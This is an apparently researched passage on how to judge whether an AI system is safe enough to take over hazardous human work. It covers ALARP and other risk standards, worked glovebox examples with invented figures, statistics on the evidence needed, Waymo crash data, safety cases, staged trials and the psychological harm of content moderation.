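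The rule for the middle region, usually shortened to ALARP, comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. Under the judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. The court added that the sacrifice should count for less as the risk grows, as HSE also notes.

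SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that now governs safety at work in Britain. That makes it a slightly odd foundation for criminal enforcement. But HSE has built its guidance on the case, so a site in Britain has to plan for the test.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a calculation, in which a company may leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor starts at one and rises with the risk. HSE's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life would avoid casualties valued at £9,283 at 2003 prices. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even in this case, so it might be reasonable to spend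 up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

A robot that spares people a dose counts as a safety measure under this rule, and a site has to buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Savings make refusal harder to justify, because HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its inspectors of hazardous installations, compares the risk reduction with the net sacrifice. If the robot costs £200,000 and saves £150,000 in wages and protective suits, the site can weigh only £50,000 against the dose avoided.

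When a company wants to replace a person who is there for safety with a cheaper AI system, the savings may not be enough to justify the change. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against established good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. If good practice requires a second person to check each valve before a restart, the company has to show that the software catches at least as many errors before it drops that check, however much money it would save. A cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering.

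### Why "as far as possible" was unworkable

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no allowance for cost. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that nobody could comply with this requirement as written.

Their evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the revised version required them to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about how far risk had to be reduced before a product could go on sale. Manufacturers still considered cost, and some consultants advised them to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

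A designer can always add another precaution, so if a rule doesn't say when to stop, people will settle on an unofficial stopping point. For medical devices, that was the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the term so vague that it was circular, since it was unclear whether standards had to follow the state of the art or determined it. In practice it seemed to mean whatever good companies were already doing. Under such a standard, large technology companies would have a big say in how much risk the public bears, and they may change their minds for commercial reasons.

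The rule also leaves out how a precaution affects the machine's usefulness. Limiting cars to five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but nobody proposes it because cars would then be of little use. On a nuclear site, making a machine less useful can also make people less safe. A robot that stops whenever its model's output is slightly uncertain will hit very little, but people will have to keep entering the hazardous area to restart it.

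Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, because it lets companies consider cost but gives safety more weight. They conceded that "as far as possible" sends a useful signal to reckless companies, and that judging what is reasonable leaves room for disagreement and self-interest. They therefore wanted regulators and the people affected to help make that judgement. The final 2024 Act requires providers to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible", and they must still judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is better than the original, but it still doesn't specify how providers should weigh cost.

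### At least as good as what exists

Other rules start from current performance. French railways use GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Applying the rule requires a good record of how the old system performed, but not a value for a life or a table of tolerable risks. The rule also tends to raise standards, because each improvement becomes the reference for the next system.

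Because the rule compares overall safety, it permits a new system to be worse in one respect if it is better in another. A driverless train could pass even if it hit more track workers than the old one, provided it saved enough passengers at the platform edge. The standard also depends on the existing system, so a poor AI system can pass if a site's present inspections are very bad.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. It also held that if the balance is clearly positive, technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the vehicles. The commission did not require an automated vehicle to avoid every crash that a person would have avoided, so new kinds of accident are permissible if the vehicles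 prevent enough of the existing kinds.

The United Kingdom added a stricter comparison in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the wording of the careless driving offence, so the Act applies roughly the same standard to the software as the law already applies to each driver. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

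UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, turns this imaginary driver into a test. It models a careful driver who, when a car cuts in ahead, starts to brake about three quarters of a second after perceiving the danger. The system should avoid any such crash that this driver could have avoided. UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, had set June 2026 as its target for a broader regulation on automated driving, so companies borrowing the road standard for a mine or chemical works should check the current text. The method is useful wherever engineers can describe competent performance this precisely.

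### Which human?

Comparing the risk of using an AI system with the risk of using a person requires specifying which person. Suppose an AI system at a site misses 40 of every 1,000 leaks. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Leaks missed per 1,000 | Is the AI at least as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inspects | 1,000 | Yes |
| Average inspector, tired and new ones included | 60 | Yes |
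| Careful and competent inspector | 30 | No |
| Careful and competent inspector with a better detector | 15 | No |

The argument for comparing the AI with the average inspector is that the AI would replace the inspectors the site actually has. If the site refuses the AI until it misses only 30, the inspectors will go on missing 60 in the meantime. Holding the AI to the careful inspector's standard can therefore lead to more deaths.

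However, an average baseline rewards bad management, because a site that trains its inspectors poorly and keeps them on double shifts gives its AI an easier target to beat. Such a baseline is also unfair to anyone who would otherwise have had a good inspector. Average road safety figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driving system that beats the average may still be more dangerous than a sober, well-rested driver.

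The last row matters most in practice. If a better detector costs a few thousand pounds and halves the misses, ALARP would oblige the site to consider it anyway, so the site has more options than today's inspectors and the AI. A fair baseline is the best arrangement of people and tools that the site could reasonably put in place. The present average is still useful for checking how much harm the site does by waiting. The top row is relevant only where nobody would go in, as with the fuel debris at Fukushima.

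Nuclear plants are better placed than most to find these numbers. CNSC, ONR and NRC observe that people's capabilities and weaknesses are now well established, and that developing baselines for human performance is a basic part of human factors engineering. The AI and the inspectors must inspect the same rooms, because a system that is given only clean, well-lit ones will look better than it is. Sites should also compare the harm that errors cause and not only the number of errors, since an AI that misses 40 pinholes may be safer than an inspector who misses one burst pipe.

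### When a saving can buy extra deaths

Companies also compare people and machines on cost. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give a formula that combines cost with risk. An organisation that wants to minimise its risk-adjusted cost replaces a person with an AI system when

*C′* + *λR′* < *C* + *λR*.

*C* is the cost of the person, and *R* is the risk of using them, such as mistakes, absence or resignation. *C′* and *R′* are the same quantities for the AI. The weight *λ* is how much the organisation cares about risk compared with money.

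One sensible implication is that an AI system that costs less to run can still be the worse choice if it is unreliable enough. Under the formula, the AI system is the better choice as long as its added risk, *R′* − *R*, is smaller than the saving divided by *λ*.

The objection follows from the rearrangement. In an invented example, a company measures risk in expected deaths and sets *λ* at £2 million per death. If the AI saves £400,000 a year, the formula allows up to 0.2 extra expected deaths a year, or one every five years. If the saving doubles, so does the number of extra deaths allowed, and the formula sets no upper limit.

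One defence of the formula is that every practical safety rule puts a price on life. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.3 million in 2003, and a company that spends without limit on one hazard has less for the others. But HSE weighs cost against lives only when the risk is below a ceiling, and its disproportion factor gives extra weight to safety. In the formula, by contrast, the company chooses *λ* itself and may set it at zero.

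The company also chooses what to count. Banerjee and Singh build *R′* from reliability, compliance and reputation, which are all the organisation's own concerns. A neighbour's death counts in the formula only to the extent that it affects one of them. Radiation can cause a cancer that appears decades later and nobody can trace to the site, so the formula might hardly count that cancer.

Banerjee and Singh present the rule as a theorem about minimising an organisation's cost under stated assumptions, and leave legal and political responses outside the model. They also show that adding constraints, such as regulatory bounds or a minimum share of human work, can change the best allocation. This suggests that a site can correct the rule by first ruling out any option that exceeds a limit for workers or the public, or that is less safe than the chosen baseline, and then choosing among the remaining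 options by cost.

Even then, a small error in estimating *R′* can reverse the decision when the two totals are close, because the basic model assigns the whole task to the AI as soon as the AI's total falls below the person's.

### The glovebox in numbers

The robotic glovebox is a good test of these rules because it can protect workers but also endanger people outside the facility. CNSC, ONR and NRC give no figures for it, so all the doses and accident rates below are invented.

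Suppose four workers at a glovebox each receive 5 millisieverts a year, for a collective dose of 0.02 person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, this corresponds to 0.001 expected deaths a year. A machine would remove this dose, but the technicians who maintain it would receive a collective dose of 0.002 person-sieverts a year, or 0.0001 expected deaths. Using the machine would therefore reduce expected deaths by 0.0009 a year.

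The machine might also breach the box more often than the workers did. If a breach kills *L* people on average, the machine is better on expected deaths as long as the number of breaches it adds each year is below

0.0009 / *L*.

In one version, a breach contaminates only the workshop and gives ten people 20 millisieverts each. That is 0.2 person-sieverts, or 0.01 expected deaths, and the machine comes out ahead until it adds 0.09 breaches a year, about one every eleven years. In another version, the contamination escapes and the public receives 10 person-sieverts in total, or 0.5 expected deaths. The limit falls to 0.0018 breaches a year, about one in 560 years. The machine and the benefit to workers are identical in both versions, but the second demands fifty times the reliability. (Proving such a low rate is a separate and much harder problem.)

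The 5% figure matches the rounded value used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) reports that estimates of cancer risk had changed little since 1990, and keeps about 5% per sievert as an overall fatal risk for protection purposes. Its more detailed cancer coefficients, which also give some weight to non-fatal cases, are 5.5% per sievert for the whole population and 4.1% for adults of working age. As ICRP explains elsewhere, such coefficients are averages over sex, age and population, so they don't give any particular worker's risk.

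The choice of coefficient matters less than how the public dose is spread. When every harm is a radiation dose and one coefficient applies to everyone, the coefficient cancels out, and the first limit is 18 person-millisieverts saved divided by 200 lost. Using the separate values for workers and the public lowers the second limit from 0.0018 to about 0.0013. A public dose of ten person-sieverts could mean 100 millisieverts for each of a hundred people or a tenth of a millisievert for each of a hundred thousand, and ICRP advises against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across a large population.

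The other rules set different tests for the same box. Each worker's risk is 1 in 4,000 a year, which is below HSE's ceiling for workers but far above the broadly acceptable level, so ALARP applies. At HSE's 2003 values, which count a cancer death double, a machine that added no breaches would bring a benefit of about £60,000 over 25 years. The site might have to spend up to £600,000 on it with a disproportion factor of 10, or up to about £180,000 with a factor of 3.

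If we applied the test for self-driving cars to glovebox work, a machine would fail if it breached the box more often than a careful and competent worker. Even one extra breach a century would be enough to fail it, although in the workshop example the machine would save far more lives than it took. The test works reasonably well for cars because passengers are on board whoever drives. But giving glovebox work to a machine also takes the worker out of danger, and comparing skill alone leaves out that benefit.

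### What averages hide

Suppose the machine in the public version adds exactly 0.0018 breaches a year. Total expected deaths are then the same with or without the machine. They fall by 0.001 among the four workers combined, and rise by 0.0001 among the maintenance crew and 0.0009 among the neighbours. The unchanged total doesn't show that most of the risk removed from the workers now falls on people who only live near the site.

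Many people would object to that transfer even if it slightly reduced the total risk. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. Germany's ethics commission went further and held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. ICRP's system limits each person's dose as well as requiring that protection be optimised, so a low total dose cannot justify an excessive dose to one person. A site can similarly calculate the change in risk for each group and check each result against that group's limit before adding them up.

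Transferring the risk is objectionable partly because the people who receive it may not have consented. Glovebox workers are paid and trained, and their dosimeters show the dose they have absorbed, while the neighbours may not know that the glovebox exists. HSE makes some allowance for this by setting a limit for the public that is ten times stricter than the one for workers. But a worker's consent can be weak too if the site is the only large employer in the area, and a technician who agreed to maintain pumps may not have agreed to retrieve robots. In 2007, ICRP first mentioned the need to account for the views of the people concerned when optimising protection. For an AI system, that consultation has to happen before the purchase, while refusal is still possible.

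Expected deaths also make a rare catastrophe look small. In HSE's chemical plant example, removing the chance of an accident that would kill 20 people was worth at most about £93,000. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out harm other than casualties. HSE counts evacuations, food bans and restrictions on land use among the things a safety measure can prevent, and the harm from these can far exceed the direct injuries. HSE also judges accidents that kill 50 or more people at once separately, and treats the risk as intolerable if the chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A site can apply that test to an AI system even when the system would cause fewer expected deaths than a person. It should also allow for common-cause failures at other sites that use the same model.

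Estimates are also worst for rare events. HSE warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A machine that engineers expect to add 0.001 breaches a year passes the 0.0018 limit, but it would fail if the true figure were three times higher. The site could then run for decades without a breach to reveal the mistake.

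## How much evidence shows that an AI system is safe enough for the role?

A machine that has never failed may be very reliable, or it may not have run for long enough to fail. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high its failure rate could be. If the machine has run for *n* hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n* per hour.

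The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a machine would have at least a 5% chance of running for *n* hours without a failure. If failures happen at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*λn*). Setting this chance to 5% gives *λ* = 2.996/*n*, which rounds to 3/*n*.

To show that a machine fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a site needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. One machine running continuously would take 34 years to reach that total, and ten identical machines could reach it in three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

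The rule works for visits or years as well as hours. The table applies it to the invented inspection robot and glovebox from the earlier examples, and counts every breach as one the machine added.

| What the site wants to show | Clean record it needs | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection robot needs rescue on fewer than 1 visit in 8 | 24 visits | About 3 months |
| A machine fails less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
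| The glovebox has fewer than 0.09 breaches a year (only the workshop is at risk) | 33 years | 33 years |
| The glovebox has fewer than 0.0018 breaches a year (the public is at risk) | 1,667 years | 1,667 years |

A site's operators can therefore have good evidence within months that a robot keeps inspectors out of danger, but still know very little about the risk of a rare accident that would hurt people living nearby.

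The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that future conditions resemble past ones and that somebody notices every failure. For example, a robot's clean record in dry, well-lit rooms does not show that it will be safe in wet or dark ones.

### The record on the roads

Self-driving cars offer the best test of this arithmetic, because they cover long distances and people already count crashes. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

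That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that cars were safe in terms of both deaths and injuries before they went on sale.

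A decade later, Waymo has driven about as far as that minimum. The company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
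| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The human baseline comes from police reports and official mileage figures, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

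A company's account of its own safety needs checking, and researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have partly checked Waymo's. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies must file with the US government. Because many of the crashes were tiny bumps, the researchers counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, very close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

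The study depends on judgement about how serious each crash was, and on mileage that only Waymo publishes. Its evidence is also much weaker for smaller subsets of the data. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

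The biggest remaining gap in the evidence is about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymo cars, but human drivers in the same places had only about one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles. Human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without one. Waymo says that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths, and it does not report them separately from serious injuries. The cars probably prevent deaths, since they avoid so many serious crashes, but this assumes that their worst crashes become rarer along with their ordinary ones, which the data can't yet confirm.

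### Why hazardous sites have less to go on

Few dangerous jobs produce as much experience as 271 million miles of driving. Taxis do roughly the same work thousands of times a day, whereas a bomb-disposal unit may have a few dozen missions a year. To show that its robot fails on fewer than one mission in a hundred, the unit would need about 300 successes in a row. Reactor operators try to prevent serious emergencies, so they may never see how an AI adviser performs in one.

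Combining records from several sites would help only if the sites are alike. Even for taxis, Waymo advises against comparing its cars with the national average, because crash rates vary so much between places. Chemical plants may differ in layout, lighting, chemicals and maintenance. A combined hundred years without an accident at ten plants would be weak evidence that the system is safe at an eleventh with older pipes.

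AI systems also change. If a supplier replaces a model every six months, a machine that runs continuously gets only 4,380 hours on each version. Even 4,380 hours without a failure can't rule out a rate of one failure per 1,460 hours. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too little, and points out that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but a site can't use the combined data to determine whether last week's update is safe. Waymo relies on separate reviews before each release for that.

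A site could get around the shortage of accident data by counting more common events, such as the glovebox arm touching the wall without breaking through. This assumes that touches and breaches have the same cause. A human operator who often brushes the wall is probably careless, and so more likely to damage it. But an AI system could go years without touching the wall and then drive the arm straight through it when a reflection interferes with its camera. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that AI systems may fail differently from both people and conventional machines.

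#### When nobody can calculate the failure rate

Engineers can assess ordinary equipment without relying on counts of how often the finished machine fails. For example, they can test a valve's spring, learn how it wears out and calculate how the valve will behave. When CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote their 2024 paper, engineers had no such method for AI components, and nobody could clearly trace how an AI system's output follows from its input. The regulators also thought most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of their safety.

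The rule of three does not fill this gap, because it gives an upper limit for how often a system fails under the conditions in which it has run but does not explain why it fails. The failure rate may change when the conditions change, and engineers have no theory to predict by how much.

Simpler equipment that limits what the AI can do, such as a mechanical stop on a robotic arm, can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that the system is safe. Suppose the arm runs for 3,000 hours without ordering its gripper into the containment wall, and engineers test the stop 3,000 times without a failure. By the rule of three, the arm gives such an order less than once in 1,000 hours and the stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A breach requires both, so if they are independent, it happens less than about once in a million hours. Showing the same for the arm alone would take three million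 hours, or 342 years.

The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. A malfunctioning model might repeat the same bad command a thousand times in an hour, and the stop would then probably fail once. A dropped load might also disrupt the camera and bend the stop. The site has to look for such connections, but this is an ordinary engineering problem and far easier than predicting everything the model might do.

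### What a benchmark can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. For hazardous work, a model might have to identify the dangers in photographs and descriptions of workplaces. Such a test costs little to run, is repeatable, and can cover accidents that nobody would stage at a real site. It is useful for rejecting a model that fails to identify chlorine as toxic, or for detecting that a new version is worse at spotting gas cylinders near a flame.

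A model with a high test score may still make errors regularly on the job. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions correctly. Even if the questions are a random sample of the situations it will face, by the rule of three we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A model that reviews 2,000 photographs a day could therefore misjudge an average of about six a day.

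Benchmark questions are also rarely a random sample of the situations a system would face on the job. Their writers tend to choose situations that experts agree about and can describe clearly, and a developer may have trained the model on some of the same material. A question that asks the model to name the danger in a picture also reveals that there is one. On a real site, the model may pass a leaking drum while planning a delivery, and nobody will prompt it to look. Even if it recognises the leak, it may not stop the delivery.

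A model that scores 98% may have missed 20 questions about minor trip hazards or every question about hydrogen fluoride, so site staff should read its wrong answers as well as its score.

A benchmark score also applies only to conditions like those of the test, just as approval applies only to a particular role. A poor score on a relevant benchmark is a good reason to reject a model, but a good score only justifies moving on to more realistic tests.

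### Building a safety case

No single result can show that an AI system is safe enough, so a site has to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which explains how they fit together. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The regulator sets the goal, and the plant's operator has to show how it will meet that goal. This approach suits new technology because detailed rules tend to lag behind it.

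Here is how a site might build a case for the robotic glovebox, with invented details.

1. **The claim** states exactly what the site wants to establish. "The robot is safe" is too vague. A better claim is that version 4 of the system, repacking dry waste in glovebox 7, will cause fewer than 0.0018 breaches a year.
2. **The argument** explains why the claim should be true by dividing it into smaller claims. The model rarely orders the arm towards the wall, a mechanical stop catches the arm when it does, and technicians can free a jammed arm without opening the box.
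3. **The evidence** supports each smaller claim separately. The site might use operating logs for the model, load tests for the stop, and timed drills for the technicians.
4. **The doubts** are reasons why the argument might fail even if all the evidence is accurate. Perhaps the load tests used a new stop and the real one will corrode. The site can answer a doubt with further tests, restrict the role to avoid it, or state openly that the doubt remains.

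People can easily skip the argument connecting evidence to a claim, because a good test result seems sufficient on its own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published outline of a safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supported the claim. In the glovebox case, 3,000 clean hours would support a claim about dry waste, but somebody would have to argue that those hours also apply to wet waste, and might discover that they don't.

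In their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) approach, Habli and colleagues divide the case for an AI system into four connected arguments. One covers ethics, including whether the people affected accept the trade-offs. Another covers the whole system around the AI, such as the stop and the technicians. A third covers a model trained for a specific purpose, and mainly has to justify the data used to train and test it. The fourth covers a general-purpose model, and uses tests of its capabilities, outside audits and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

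A glovebox with a narrow vision model would need the first three. A language-model agent that plans the repacking would also need the fourth, and its developer would hold much of the evidence. Habli and colleagues observe that work on safety cases for the most advanced models mostly examines what a model can do apart from any particular setting. A site can use that work as part of its case, but it still has to make its own argument about glovebox 7.

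### Justifying a decision already made

Critics of safety cases usually say that people write them to defend decisions they have already made. A manager who has bought a robot wants a document that lets it start work, and an engineer can nearly always find evidence for a conclusion chosen in advance. The result is "paper safety", a long document that changes nothing at the plant. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which a review highlighted after Britain's air force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a way to regulate. Industries have adopted them because they seem sensible.

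Feakins and colleagues think the danger is especially great for the most advanced AI models. Developers and researchers have tended to treat the safety case as an argument to assemble once the model exists, when deciding whether to release it. Such a case can amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers test their designs, but they also rely on the choices they made earlier to prevent a crash. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

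Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly. In their view, the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence. That work should begin with the design, when the machine is still easy to change in response to the hazards found, and continue until the system is retired. If the glovebox team had started its case before choosing a robot, it might have picked an arm too weak to break the wall.

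This is a good answer to the complaint about timing but only a partial answer to the one about bias, because a team can spend ten years collecting evidence for the conclusion it wants. There is also still no proof that well-made safety cases prevent accidents. It is therefore worth checking whether a particular case has led anyone to alter the design, narrow the role or delay the start. If it hasn't, it was probably written to win approval.

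One proposed remedy is for reviewers to read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Whether or not it uses a risk case, a site would benefit from paying someone outside the project to look for reasons not to give the system the role.

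### Trials in stages

A site can gather evidence in stages, each more realistic than the last. Some of that evidence can only come from real work, but the site shouldn't let the AI system do everything at once to get it.

**Simulation** comes first because failures there hurt nobody. RAND's researchers proposed it as an alternative to road testing, along with mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but it can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because those aren't in the records.

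**Running beside a person** tests the AI system on the real site without giving it any control. An inspector examines the room as usual, while the model judges the same photographs and nobody acts on its answers. The difficulty is again that leaks are rare. The model would have to catch about 100 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 3%, the careful inspector's rate in the earlier example, and that would take a decade in a room with ten leaks a year. The comparison also can't reveal leaks that both the model and the inspector overlook. A site can reduce both problems by planting harmless fakes, much as the Sellafield trial used blue chalk to stand in for contamination.

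This stage can't show what happens when the system's decisions are carried out. For example, if a model recommends closing a valve but the valve stays open, the test can't show how the model would respond to the pressure that would have built up behind it.

**Limited control** lets the system act where its mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. Waymo introduces its cars this way. In July 2026 it was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It was also about to send cars without a specialist to four new cities, where only employees could ride at first. In Houston and Dallas it carried people from a waiting list for about six months before it opened the service to everyone in August. A chemical plant could similarly let a system control water pumps before acid pumps.

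When a person can take over from the AI system, the site has to count the takeovers. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of self-driving cars study each takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. A trial with forty takeovers and no accidents may mean that an excellent supervisor kept a dangerous machine from causing any.

Before each stage starts, the site should write down its pass mark and the results that would end the trial. Otherwise, the site can easily redefine success after a disappointing result. A safety case written to reach a required conclusion has the same problem.

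The rule of three also helps to decide how much to risk next. After *n* hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* per hour, so another *n* hours could bring three failures on average. Before starting another stage of the same length, the site should ask whether it could tolerate three failures. It probably could if the pumps were carrying water. If even one failure would release acid into the town, the failure-free run on water is not enough, and the site needs a separate safeguard that contains the acid when the AI system fails.

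## How do people and machines differ in the harm they suffer and cause?

People and machines differ in how a job affects them and in whether their failures happen one at a time or all at once. Failure rates don't measure either difference, so a site could have good reason to prefer people to machines, or machines to people, even if their failure rates were identical.

### Injury and damage

A worker who loses a hand or develops cancer may never fully recover, but if a robot loses its gripper, its owner can buy a replacement and load a copy of the same software. Engineers can also test how much radiation a robot can take by exposing a spare one until it fails, but they may not test a human inspector this way.

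Damage to a machine can still harm people. Radiation, heat and dust disable electronics and motors, and at Fukushima radiation disabled a camera on the debris robot. If a heavy robot breaks down in the only pipe into a reactor vessel, it blocks the work until someone removes it, and the people who do so are exposed to radiation. The price of a new robot may then be the smallest part of the loss. A site that treats its machines as expendable should still plan where they can safely break down.

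### What content moderation does to people

Some work harms people psychologically. Content moderators review posts that users or software have flagged, and remove those that break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that a decision usually takes about 10 to 30 seconds, and moderators sometimes make thousands in a shift. Much of the material is banal, but some of it shows extreme violence or the sexual abuse of children.

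In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors. They also recruited 19 moderators around Seattle and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support. Everyone filled in questionnaires about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression, and trained interviewers also assessed the Seattle groups.

| Group | Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | Probable depression (questionnaire) | Current PTSD (interview) |
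|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | 26% | 48% | Not interviewed |
| 19 US moderators | 26% | 42% | 5% (one person) |
| 26 US data labellers and support workers | 15% | 31% | 0% |

The questionnaire identified five of the 19 US moderators as probable PTSD cases, but interviewers diagnosed only one, so the results don't show that a quarter of moderators have PTSD. The interviewers did find some harm. Moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, although their average was below clinical levels. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with no one in the comparison group.

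Spence and DeMarco surveyed the roughly 200 moderators at one company, and 160 replied. This high response rate makes it less likely that mainly distressed people took part. About 24% reported moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in an earlier anonymous online survey. In Rzeczpospolita's *Moderatorka treści online o ciemnych stronach swojej pracy* (2026), the head of communications at Foxglove, a British organisation that supports moderators in lawsuits against platforms, said that 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been examined and that all of them had PTSD. This may be true of those 144 people, but it is a campaigner's account of one group and can't be used as a rate for the occupation.

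It is less clear how much the amount of exposure matters. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link with hours per day, but most of their moderators spent only two to four hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers cap it, so there was little variation to study. Stress, negative thoughts and avoidance predicted symptoms better. (Negative thoughts are also a symptom of depression, so that link is hard to interpret.)

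Neither study assessed people before they became moderators, so neither can prove that the job caused their distress. And of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing.

Some remedies don't require AI. According to Rzeczpospolita, moderators can skip some of the worst items, but each skip lowers their accuracy score and can reduce their bonus. An employer could stop penalising skips immediately.

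### What platforms handed to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that AI systems would take over more content moderation during the next few years, including repetitive reviews of graphic content. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to rely less on moderators from contractors such as Accenture.

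Language models have quickly replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

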